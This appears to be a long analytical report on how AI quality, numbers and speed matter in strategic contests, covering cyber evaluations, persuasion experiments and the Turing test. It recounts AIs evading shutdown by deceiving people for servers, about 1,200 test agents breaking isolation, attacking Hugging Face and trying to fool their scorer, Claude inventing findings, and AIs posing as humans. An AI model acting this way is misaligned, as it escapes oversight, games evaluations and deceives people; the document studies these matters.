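Whoever leads in AI will probably face rivals with slightly older versions of it. These rivals can copy published ideas, steal secrets or learn from seeing that something is possible. Bostrom accepts that imitation usually helps those who are behind, but thinks it may stop working once they fall so far behind that they don't understand what they are copying or lack the equipment to use it.

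The value of a small lead depends on the contest. If both sides' systems can find the flaws that matter in a piece of software, a slightly better system gains little, and the number of copies may decide who finds them first. If only one side's system can find a certain flaw, the other side can't make up for that by running more copies, but it can disconnect the computer running the software. A defender with weaker AI often has simple options like this, which may be expensive but don't require it to outthink the attacker.

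Sabotage by rivals could also prevent a country from gaining a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, as Pimpale describes it, argues that countries which believed a rival was about to gain such an advantage would have a strong incentive to sabotage its AI projects first, by hacking or by force. Pimpale considers leading AI development quite vulnerable to both. Large data centres are hard to hide, so the hardware that provides quantity and speed is also a target.

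Dependence on hardware is also a serious weakness for an AI that acts against its owners, since people could switch off the computers. Karnofsky replies that AIs would look for computers that were safe from shutdown. They could pay or deceive people into renting servers for them, or take over a company's machines while appearing to still do the company's work. From there they could earn money and recruit more people. Eventually they might have enough weapons to deter an attack, as many small countries do.

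Criminals or governments already do most of these things. The difficulty is doing all of them unnoticed, against people who also have AI. A few dozen chips in a rented building are easy to overlook, but hundreds of millions of copies would use a lot of electricity and equipment, which somebody would have to supply.

Losing hardware reduces the quantity of AI cognition more than its quality. If an attack destroyed 99% of an owner's chips, the owner could run only about 1% as many copies at the same speed. But the trained model is a file that one backup can preserve, and the best copy can think as well as before if enough chips remain to run it. A side that relies on quality can therefore recover from losing data centres more easily than one that relies on numbers. However, that side can also lose its advantage more suddenly if a rival steals the file.

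### Which dimension matters in which contest?

The table gives the dimension that should matter most in six kinds of contest, assuming that each side has at least basic competence in the other two:

| Contest | Most useful dimension | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating one treaty | Quality | Only one plan goes forward, and a bad offer may be impossible to withdraw |
| Inventing a weapon nobody has thought of | Quality | More average attempts may all miss the same idea |
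| Searching thousands of systems for known kinds of flaw | Quantity | The searches are independent, and a test shows when one succeeds |
| Winning over millions of people one by one | Quantity | Each person can talk to a separate copy |
| Stopping an attack already in progress | Speed | A correct response is useless after the damage |
| A long war of attrition | Quantity, if many can engage at once | Under the square law, doubling numbers is worth four times the effectiveness |

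Real conflicts combine several of these dimensions. A cyber attack might begin with a broad search for weak systems, which benefits from quantity, and continue with an intrusion that has to move faster than the defenders. If the attackers then have to decide what to demand and when to stop, they need good judgment, which neither numbers nor speed can provide.

Quality also helps a strategist choose which contests to enter. A side with a few excellent copies would avoid a war of attrition and try to win through one well-chosen alliance or invention. But its rivals can refuse to negotiate and attack in a thousand places at once. The better strategist may then have an excellent plan for each attack but too few copies to carry them all out.

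## What have games, cyber operations and persuasion shown so far?

AI systems have beaten skilled people at several kinds of contest, but the results rarely show whether better thinking, more copies or faster action was responsible. The cleanest test comes from persuasion, where an AI that clearly beat elite debaters did no better than them once researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. In most of the other cases, at least two of the three factors changed together.

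### AlphaStar and the speed of clicking

In the war game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and direct their units in real time, while seeing only part of the map. Professionals take more than 300 actions a minute, according to Scientific American. In December 2018, AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat two professionals. Critics objected that it had superhuman speed and precision.

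*Did AlphaStar just click faster?* summarises one critic's analysis, which found that AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 actions a minute in bursts lasting five seconds, and 1,500 for fractions of a second. At 1,000 actions a minute, a player gives 83 orders in five seconds, while a professional at 300 actions a minute gives 25. That could be enough to pull damaged units out of a battle one by one before they die. The faster of two players following the same plan would then win the battle. Under Lanchester's square law, the advantage would also grow as the fight went on.

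Action counts are hard to compare because many of a professional's clicks only repeat an order. A commenter on the analysis distinguished effective actions from all actions, and thought that bursts of effective ones could turn a contest of strategy into one of fine control. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* considers the speed explanation mostly correct, but adds that a fair comparison also has to allow for mouse accuracy, the difference between combat and other actions, and how each side used the game's camera. In January 2019, one of the two professionals won a live game against a version of AlphaStar that had to move the camera as people do, though a single game is weak evidence.

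Speed can't fully explain AlphaStar's success, because it would have helped little without good decisions about what to build and when to fight. Earlier programs for the original StarCraft had no limit on their action rate, but none could beat professionals. Most followed hand-written rules or used simple searches.

AlphaStar may also have benefited because its opponents didn't know how it played. According to The Escapist, DeepMind brought several versions of AlphaStar, each built around a single strategy. Each version played only once, so the professionals often spotted a weakness but never faced the same version again. The matches therefore didn't test how AlphaStar would do against someone who had studied it.

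Before AlphaStar played on public servers in 2019, DeepMind limited its reaction speed and action rate, keeping its peak action rate well below that of human players. This version still reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, and ranked above 99.8% of players, so AlphaStar was a very strong player even without superhuman speed. It is harder to say how much speed contributed to the 2018 wins, because the later version was also trained differently, and outranking 99.8% of players doesn't require beating the best professionals.

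### Diplomacy and nuclear crises

Speed is much less of an advantage in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then write down their moves, which all take effect at the same time. Deciding in one second instead of ten minutes gains a player little, and each power has only one player, so quality should matter most.

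Meta's program Cicero reached human-level play in the game Diplomacy in 2022 by combining a language model with a separate system for strategic reasoning. General-purpose models were much weaker at the game. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested them on a minimal single-player version, which only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish. OpenAI's o1-mini couldn't attack other powers' units to take more supply centres, the territories that players compete for.

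Success at one game was a poor predictor of success at the others. GPT-4o finished the Diplomacy task but never drew a game of noughts and crosses against a perfect player, while o1-preview drew 90% of the time. All 16 models lost every chess game against a chess program.

Later in 2025, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues) introduced a harness that lets ordinary models play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. Larger models did best, but smaller ones played adequately, so some of the earlier failures may have come from the software around the models. Model size is only a rough guide to quality, and Duffy and colleagues note that results vary a lot from match to match. To isolate the effect of quality, an experiment would have to give every model the same number of tokens per turn and play many matches.

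Simulated nuclear crises are closer to real strategy but harder to score. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports sophisticated reasoning by leading models in such simulations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates their tendencies in scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

How often a model escalates doesn't measure its strategic ability. A model that rarely escalates may understand the danger, or its training may have made it cautious about everything. Both papers cite a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which compared language models with human experts in wargames and found differences in their behaviour. The comparison doesn't establish whose decisions were better, because nobody can check them against the outcome of a real nuclear war.

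A crisis game could test the quality of AI cognition if models and experts each played the same country many times against the same skilled opponents. A turn-based game would still leave out the danger of fast automated systems starting a war by accident.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that a model had completed the attack for the first time. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

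Both models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so a larger budget doesn't explain why Mythos Preview got further. The six-step gap is good evidence of a difference in quality, at least on this kind of task. The full difference may be larger, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

McFadyen and colleagues examined whether five models kept improving on the same network as they used more tokens. Three were still making progress at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while a newer version of Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. For the three still improving, a score depends on the token budget as well as the model.

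A small token budget also hid some ability on AISI's shorter cyber tasks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, models could normally use only 2.5 million tokens per task. Six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of these every time and did worse on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too.

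The May results also covered the newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the whole network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for both the earlier version and GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, the difference between the two versions could be luck. If they were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six about 18% of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, so the improvement is probably real. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* notes that newer models also complete more of the attack with the same number of tokens.

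Running more copies could make success more likely, but if they share one budget, each has less time to finish a long task. On five tests outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that shared the same budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, using ten attempts raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A 32-step attack, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, probably resembles the FrontierMath problems more than the exam questions.

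Extra attempts also carried unusually little risk on AISI's network, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a defended network, four failed attempts could warn the defenders before the fifth. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access, and that its performance against well-defended ones remains unknown. The results also show little about speed, because AISI reported progress by tokens used rather than by hours.

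### A spying campaign with little human labour

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a cyber espionage operation against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used copies of Claude against roughly 30 targets, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

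Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a stage that took a human operator 2 to 10 minutes to review. At that rate, one person could review the same stage for all 30 targets in one to five hours. The group could therefore pursue many targets without a skilled team for each.

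At its busiest, the operation made several requests per second across all its copies, which is faster than a person could work by hand. Ten copies that each make one request every five seconds together make two per second. The combined rate therefore shows that the work was automated, but not how much of that rate came from the speed of each copy and how much from the number of copies.

The campaign also provides little evidence of superhuman quality. The attackers mostly used widely available tools, and Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work. People had to check the results, which used up some of the time automation had saved. The scale of the activity also helped defenders, since its persistence eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

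Without a comparison, a handful of successes against about 30 targets doesn't show whether a human team would have done better or worse. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service. The campaign is better evidence for the more modest claim that AI with roughly professional skills can reduce the human labour an attack needs.

### 1,200 agents and one mistaken belief

Many more agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 joined the attack and gained access to some of Hugging Face's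 servers. METR concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active in the group for some time before the attack soon joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Karnofsky's argument about a large AI population depends on whether the copies would act together, and here hundreds did so without anyone telling them to. But they all came from one company, so the incident provides little evidence about whether rival companies' models would cooperate.

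METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with a very long time. One reason was that some agents tried experiments likely to ruin their own chances of completing their tasks. A lone agent may learn nothing from an experiment that ends its run, but the rest of a group can use the result. This benefit is separate from dividing up work or making more attempts.

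Still, the group did not reach its general goal of fooling the scorer during the period METR studied. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, so they spent much of the next few days trying to get around this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and a shortcut the agents found within hours would have worked. The 1,200 agents shared the mistake with one another and built further work on it instead of correcting it.

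METR also found it hard to tell how much coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them. The agents had a few coordinators and some rules for sharing resources, but they sometimes came into conflict, much as smaller teams have in controlled studies. Nobody ran the same tasks with 10 connected agents or 1,200 isolated ones, so we can't tell from the incident how the benefit grows with the number of agents. METR's account is also uncertain, because its investigators had six days on site and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records.

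### Why did AI persuade people better than champion debaters?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

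The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows how much further each group moved opinions than the control conversations did:

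| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 14 |

No individual debater, canvasser or member of the public reliably did better than the AI. Coaching helped the debaters so little that the improvement could have been chance.

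Limiting the AI's reply length and speed made a much larger difference. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about 55 words and wait 92 seconds, its estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of less than two points either way.

So the AI's advantage over the best human persuaders came from how much it could write in the time available. Quality mattered too, because the restricted AI still matched coached elite debaters and moved opinions about twice as far as ordinary people did. The comparison with ordinary people is less secure, because the two groups were in different experiments.

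The experiment can't fully separate the effect of reply speed from that of reply length, because the limits changed both at once. Other evidence suggests that the AI was persuasive because of how much information it gave. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

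This is a correlation, since nobody randomly assigned how many claims each persuader made. Someone who knows a subject well may make more claims and also choose better ones. A direct test would add an AI that writes long replies slowly and another that writes short replies immediately.

In a live chat, writing speed limits how much a person can say. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word reply would take over eight minutes, and six such replies would take most of an hour. In an exchange of letters, where nobody expects an immediate answer, a human could write just as much. The experiments prevented people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited, so a campaign with a stock of good answers might do better than these debaters.

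Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. A system can therefore be persuasive without giving people better reasons to change their minds.

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could also get people to act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The experiment didn't include a restricted AI, so it can't show whether speed and volume explain the difference. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, which suggests information may not have been the only reason it raised more.

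These results are averages per conversation, so they don't measure the effect of quantity. A canvasser could hold about 34 conversations of 14 minutes in an eight-hour day, while the owner of a million copies of an AI could hold a million at once, if that many people agreed to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that getting people to talk will be difficult outside a paid survey, and think that for mass persuasion the number of people reached may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is.

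### Contests that last for months or years

A strategist with distant goals has to keep an advantage while opponents study the strategy and change their own. These cases tested that only briefly, if at all:

| Case | Length | How the other side could respond |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar's 2018 matches | Minutes per game | Professionals never faced the same version twice |
| AISI's simulated network | About 20 hours of human work | No active defenders |
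| GTG-1002 | Work continued across several days | Anthropic banned accounts and warned targets |
| Hugging Face | About five days | Hugging Face cut off access |
| Persuasion | About 14 minutes per conversation | 43 debaters had two days of coaching |

The persuasion experiments are the only ones with a long follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many participants again five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Someone who needed public support for years would have to keep talking to people, and it isn't yet clear whether repeated conversations would add up or lose their effect.

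Short contests also give quick feedback, which helps people and AI systems improve, while a government that forms an alliance may wait ten years to learn whether it was a mistake. Skill at short contests may not carry over to decisions of that kind.

In most of these cases, people had also chosen the goal. The Hugging Face agents came closest to choosing their own when they turned from their assigned tasks to the scorer, but they were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them. A long-term strategist has to decide which contests are worth entering and when to give one up. A year-long Diplomacy league in which the same people and AI systems met repeatedly and remembered who had betrayed whom would test more of this, though the players would still know the rules and what counted as winning.

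## What does the Turing test reveal about an AI's capability?

The Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a person in a typed conversation. Language models have recently managed this in several experiments and failed in at least one. A pass is good evidence that an AI can pose as a human, and weaker evidence that it can handle whatever subject a judge brings up. It doesn't show how many copies of the AI its owner could run, or whether the AI thinks better or faster than people, because a machine that openly did so would give itself away.

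### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room. The man tries to convince the interrogator that he is the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator identify them correctly. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

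Turing gave some sample questions and answers. When asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the witness declines and claims never to have been able to write poetry. When asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The witness takes 15 seconds to answer a simple chess problem.

The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* objects that the sum in Turing's example can't separate people from machines, since neither would have trouble with it in half a minute. But the answer in the example is wrong. The correct sum is 105,721, and Turing probably made the mistake deliberately, because he later discusses the worry that a machine's "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic would give it away. He replies that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose to confuse the interrogator. It is harder to answer the essay's complaint that Turing's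 interrogator never follows up, although a few more questions about poetry might have been revealing.

Turing admitted that the imitation game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might think well but lose because it thinks very differently from a person. Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that it would not matter if a machine played well anyway.

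Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. The organisers of a 2014 contest treated this forecast as a pass mark. They announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed after it fooled 33% of the judges. Turing never proposed 70% as the standard, and in 1952 he said it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass.

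### What a machine has to hide

During a 30-second pause, a model that writes 50 tokens per second could produce 1,500 tokens of private reasoning to work out a better reply or decide which mistake would look most natural. The interrogator sees only a short answer and can't tell whether the machine needed the half minute or finished at once and waited. Speed can therefore help a machine pass, but the result doesn't show how fast the machine is.

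The interrogator also can't see the quantity of cognition behind a reply. A hundred copies of an AI could each draft one while another copy picked the most convincing, and they would still appear to be a single witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* mentions a human version, in which two people take turns at the keyboard and pass together.

The human standard also limits the quality of cognition that the game can detect. Suppose system A reasons about as well as an ordinary adult, while system B can design better computer chips than any engineer. If both play well, both answer a question about chip design as an ordinary adult would, and both pass. If B gives its best answer, it loses, because the answer shows that it isn't human. A more expert human witness raises the limit, because a machine compared with a chip designer can show expert knowledge of chips without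 giving itself away, but the limit can't rise above what people can do.

### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the experiment behind most recent claims that an AI has passed the test. A longer, peer-reviewed account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a second, slower version of the experiment.

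The judges were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then chose which one was human. Messages could be no longer than 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies based on their length. Some models had only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others also had a *persona* to play, an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

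For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple hand-written rules. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | 5-minute chats | 15-minute chats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
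| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. This is possible because judges can only compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, so a machine wins if it fits their idea of a person better than the real person does. Jones and Bergen concede that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had also played a slangy, introverted nineteen-year-old, as GPT-4.5 did.

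Turing test scores are a poor guide to the quality of an AI's cognition. Judges took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, though GPT-4o can write working programs and explain a legal contract, while ELIZA mostly turns people's statements back into questions. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model any better at solving problems. The Prolific judges spotted ELIZA only 73% of the time, within three points of the 70% in Turing's forecast.

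Part of the reason is that the judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they mostly mentioned writing style or how the conversation flowed. One of the most reliable reasons for judging a witness to be human was that the witness didn't know something. Some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

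Jones and Bergen argue that stylistic tricks can't fully explain the result, because in this design the machine has to seem more human than at least half of the people it competes against. That is true, but the people weren't trying to sound like a judge's idea of a person. They also hadn't been selected through testing, whereas Jones and Bergen chose the machine's persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models.

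### One wrong answer in 37

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo, an older model. They followed Turing's description as closely as they could, setting no time limit and also running the original game between a man and a woman. Participants came to a laboratory at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, practised with the chat software, and played once. The interrogator sat in a separate room with one laptop for each witness.

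Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as with a man. Of the 37 interrogators who faced GPT-4-Turbo, 36 identified it correctly, an error rate of 3%. In the game between a man and a woman, only 16 of 37 were right, an error rate of 57%. By Turing's standard, GPT-4-Turbo failed badly. GPT-5's 59% in the fifteen-minute chats would be about level with the man's 57%, although the judges and the procedure were different.

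### A pass in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to fail the imitation game in Finnish, because models have less Finnish text than English to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the formal language. In earlier experiments with people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

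In the study, 36 people played against ChatGPT 5.2 with no time limit. Each was a judge in one conversation and a witness in another. Judges wrote a question, saw both answers at the same time and said which one they thought came from a person. After at least three rounds they gave a final verdict. Of these, 17 were correct (47%), 16 were incorrect (44%) and 3 counted as undecided because the judge had marked them as uncertain.

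Judges often went wrong because they trusted colloquial Finnish. In 23 rounds they gave it as their reason for thinking that a person had written an answer, and they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. They were applying a rule that had worked in earlier games with people, where language was the most reliable clue. Questions that probed the known weaknesses of language models worked better.

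A model can still do worse in a narrower community. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a model's answers got the facts and slang right but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

The Finnish result comes from only 36 games, so it is also consistent with judges being right nearly two thirds of the time. The model passed because the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance, which is an easier criterion to meet in a small study. GPT-4.5's result is more convincing in this respect, because it beat the human witnesses by a clear margin in 254 games.

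### Why do the results differ?

| | Jones and Bergen, short chats | Jones and Bergen, long chats | Temtsin and colleagues | Segersven and Henttonen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4-Turbo | ChatGPT 5.2 |
| Time | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | No limit, 14 minutes on average | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes |
| Character | Slangy, introverted young person | The same | Student who writes formally | Ordinary young Finn, devised by the model |
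| Judges | Students and Prolific workers | Prolific workers | University community, in a laboratory | Volunteers from a university database, online |
| Judges who were right | 27% | 41% | 97% | 47% |

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits affected the results of earlier studies, since five minutes shared between two conversations leaves little time for hard questions. Their data don't give this explanation much support. All four games that ended within five minutes led to correct identifications, and game length had no significant effect on accuracy. The comparison is imperfect, because interrogators who could choose when to stop probably stopped early when the answer was obvious.

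Llama 3.1 allows a more direct comparison because it used the same persona at both lengths. Judges recruited through Prolific chose it as the human in 65% of the short chats and 56% of the long ones. More time may have helped the judges a little, but with about 150 games at each length, the nine-point gap could be due to chance.

Minutes are also a crude measure of how much questioning takes place. The Finnish games lasted up to 100 minutes, but the judges also had to answer someone else's questions and asked only about five of their own. In the fifteen-minute chats, the median conversation had 22 messages, so a typical judge got more answers from each witness in far less time.

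The instructions probably account for part of the gap. Temtsin and colleagues told their model to write formally, in no more than two sentences, with frequent human-like grammatical errors, a style few students use in chat. They also told it to delay its answers, but only the software around a model can hold back a reply. If that software didn't, speed alone could have revealed the model. In the Finnish study, the answers appeared together, so judges could learn nothing from timing, and the model had to match the length of the human's answer. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that this may have helped the model.

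Still, bad instructions alone are unlikely to explain a score of 3%. GPT-4.5 scored 36% without any persona, and even ELIZA did far better than GPT-4-Turbo. The interrogators may explain more of it. The New Zealand model claimed to be a student at the same university as many of them, so anyone who asked about campus life could compare its answer with a real student's. Something similar may have happened in California, where students chose Llama as the human 45% of the time, while Prolific workers did so 65% of the time. The New Zealand interrogators also came in person for a single game, which may have made them more careful than people earning money or course credit for eight rounds online.

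The age of the model matters too, but nobody has measured how much. To find out, someone would have to test GPT-4-Turbo and a current model using the New Zealand procedure and the same persona.

### The machine with all the answers

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a perfect performance on the Turing test wouldn't prove intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores a suitable reply for every possible conversation. When the judge types something, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Block thought this machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, even though it could talk exactly like a person.

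Nobody could build this machine, because its table of replies would be too large. If a judge could choose among only a thousand remarks at each turn, fifty turns would already allow $10^{150}$ different conversations, and the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. McDermott's more careful calculation, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a table of about $10^{22278}$ entries for fifty exchanges. Any real machine that passes a long test must therefore produce its replies using far less storage, though its method need not resemble human thought.

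Block's argument is about whether a machine thinks, not what it can do. If a table held a winning reply to everything an enemy might try, the enemy would lose whether or not the table understood anything. A more practical worry is that a machine with good stored answers only for common conversations could do well in five minutes of small talk, then fail when an opponent did something unusual. In the Californian experiment, the judges who typed nonsense, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, were the most accurate. But few judges tried this, and those who did may have been better at the test anyway.

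### Failing for reasons that don't matter

Robert French argued in 1990 that the Turing test is too hard, for an uninteresting reason. Human judgements depend on countless associations that people learn by growing up in a body and a culture. He suggested asking witnesses to rate invented words. He expected English speakers to agree that "Flugly" suits a teddy bear and that "Flugblogs" is a bad name for a breakfast cereal. They would also rate a pen higher as a weapon than a grand piano as a wheelbarrow. A machine without a human past would answer oddly and fail the test.

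He also proposed measuring whether a witness recognises a word faster just after seeing a related one, as people do. But Turing's typed messages, which hide the witness's voice and appearance, could hide exact response times too.

The encyclopedia doubts that human answers are as uniform as French believed. One of its authors thinks "Flugly" is a terrible name for a teddy bear because it resembles a rude word from his student days. Language models also learn from a huge amount of human writing, which contains many of the associations that French thought a programmer could never list.

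If French is right about some questions, failing them shows only that the machine isn't human. An AI might be able to design a new vaccine and still answer questions about cereal in ways a human wouldn't. A machine might also fail because it won't lie. The human witness is trying to help the judge, so a machine that answers truthfully when asked whether it is a machine loses at once. Jones and Bergen note that a language model with no instructions would fail for this reason. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks ability, and it is weaker still when developers train their models to be honest about being AIs.

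### What a longer interrogation could show

Turing chose conversation because it can cover almost any field. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the test on this ground in *Can Machines Think?*, arguing that a machine able to survive unrestricted questioning would also be able to do countless other intelligent things. In one of his examples, a committee refuses a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. Grammar doesn't settle whether "they" means the committee or the group, so a machine has to know something about committees, permits and protests to answer. The judge can then switch to another subject with the next question.

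The encyclopedia makes a similar reply to Keith Gunderson, who compared Turing to a salesman calling a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when it only sucks up dust. Holding a conversation takes memory, simple arithmetic, a grasp of games and politics, and much else, so doing it well in front of many judges takes more than one narrow skill. The evidence gets stronger with longer games, more expert judges and witnesses, and more repetitions.

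This defence is persuasive for a test that nobody has yet run. In such a test, a chip designer, a lawyer and a diplomat might each question a machine for a day, with an equally qualified colleague as the human witness. The diplomat could describe a crisis, ask for a plan, and then change the facts to see whether the plan still made sense. A machine that passed many such tests would probably have broad professional skill. Five minutes of small talk provide very little evidence of such skill, and Dennett himself warned against relying on watered-down versions of the test.

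Even the day-long test would cover only what a person can show by typing, so its judges couldn't see whether the machine could carry out its plan for a year against a rival who kept adapting. The diplomat could also assess professional skill more easily by asking the same questions without making the machine pretend to be human.

### What passing is worth to a strategist

An AI that can pose as a person can recruit helpers who would refuse to work for a machine, befriend an employee who has useful passwords, or join a discussion as an ordinary citizen. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones says that people should be much less confident that a stranger online is human. He and Bergen use Dennett's phrase "counterfeit people" for systems that can reliably pose as a person.

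Some deceptions are easier outside the laboratory, because most people aren't looking for a machine and have no real person to compare it with. Others are harder, because the target can ask for a video call, check an identity document or suggest meeting. Posing as a particular colleague also requires knowing facts that only the colleague would know. Sounding human isn't enough to persuade someone to act, so persuasion needs separate experiments.

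The ability becomes much more valuable when an owner can use it in many conversations at once. In the fifteen-minute chats, a witness sent about 11 messages of at most 300 characters each. That is at most about 800 tokens, which a model writing 50 tokens per second could produce in under 20 seconds. A model that has to type at a human pace to hide its speed is therefore idle for most of the conversation, but its owner loses little, because the same writing capacity could serve around fifty conversations at once. Private reasoning and the memory needed for each conversation would reduce this number.

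A fraudster who holds 100,000 conversations will find a hundred victims even if only one target in a thousand believes him. The volume of messages can itself deceive. A thousand letters to a politician from invented citizens create the appearance of public anger, which a single letter can't do, however well written.

Secret operations gain less from scale, because each extra copy of the AI is another chance of exposure. Once a company has caught one copy posing as an employee, it will start checking other employees for the same habits.

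### Forecasts that depend on the test

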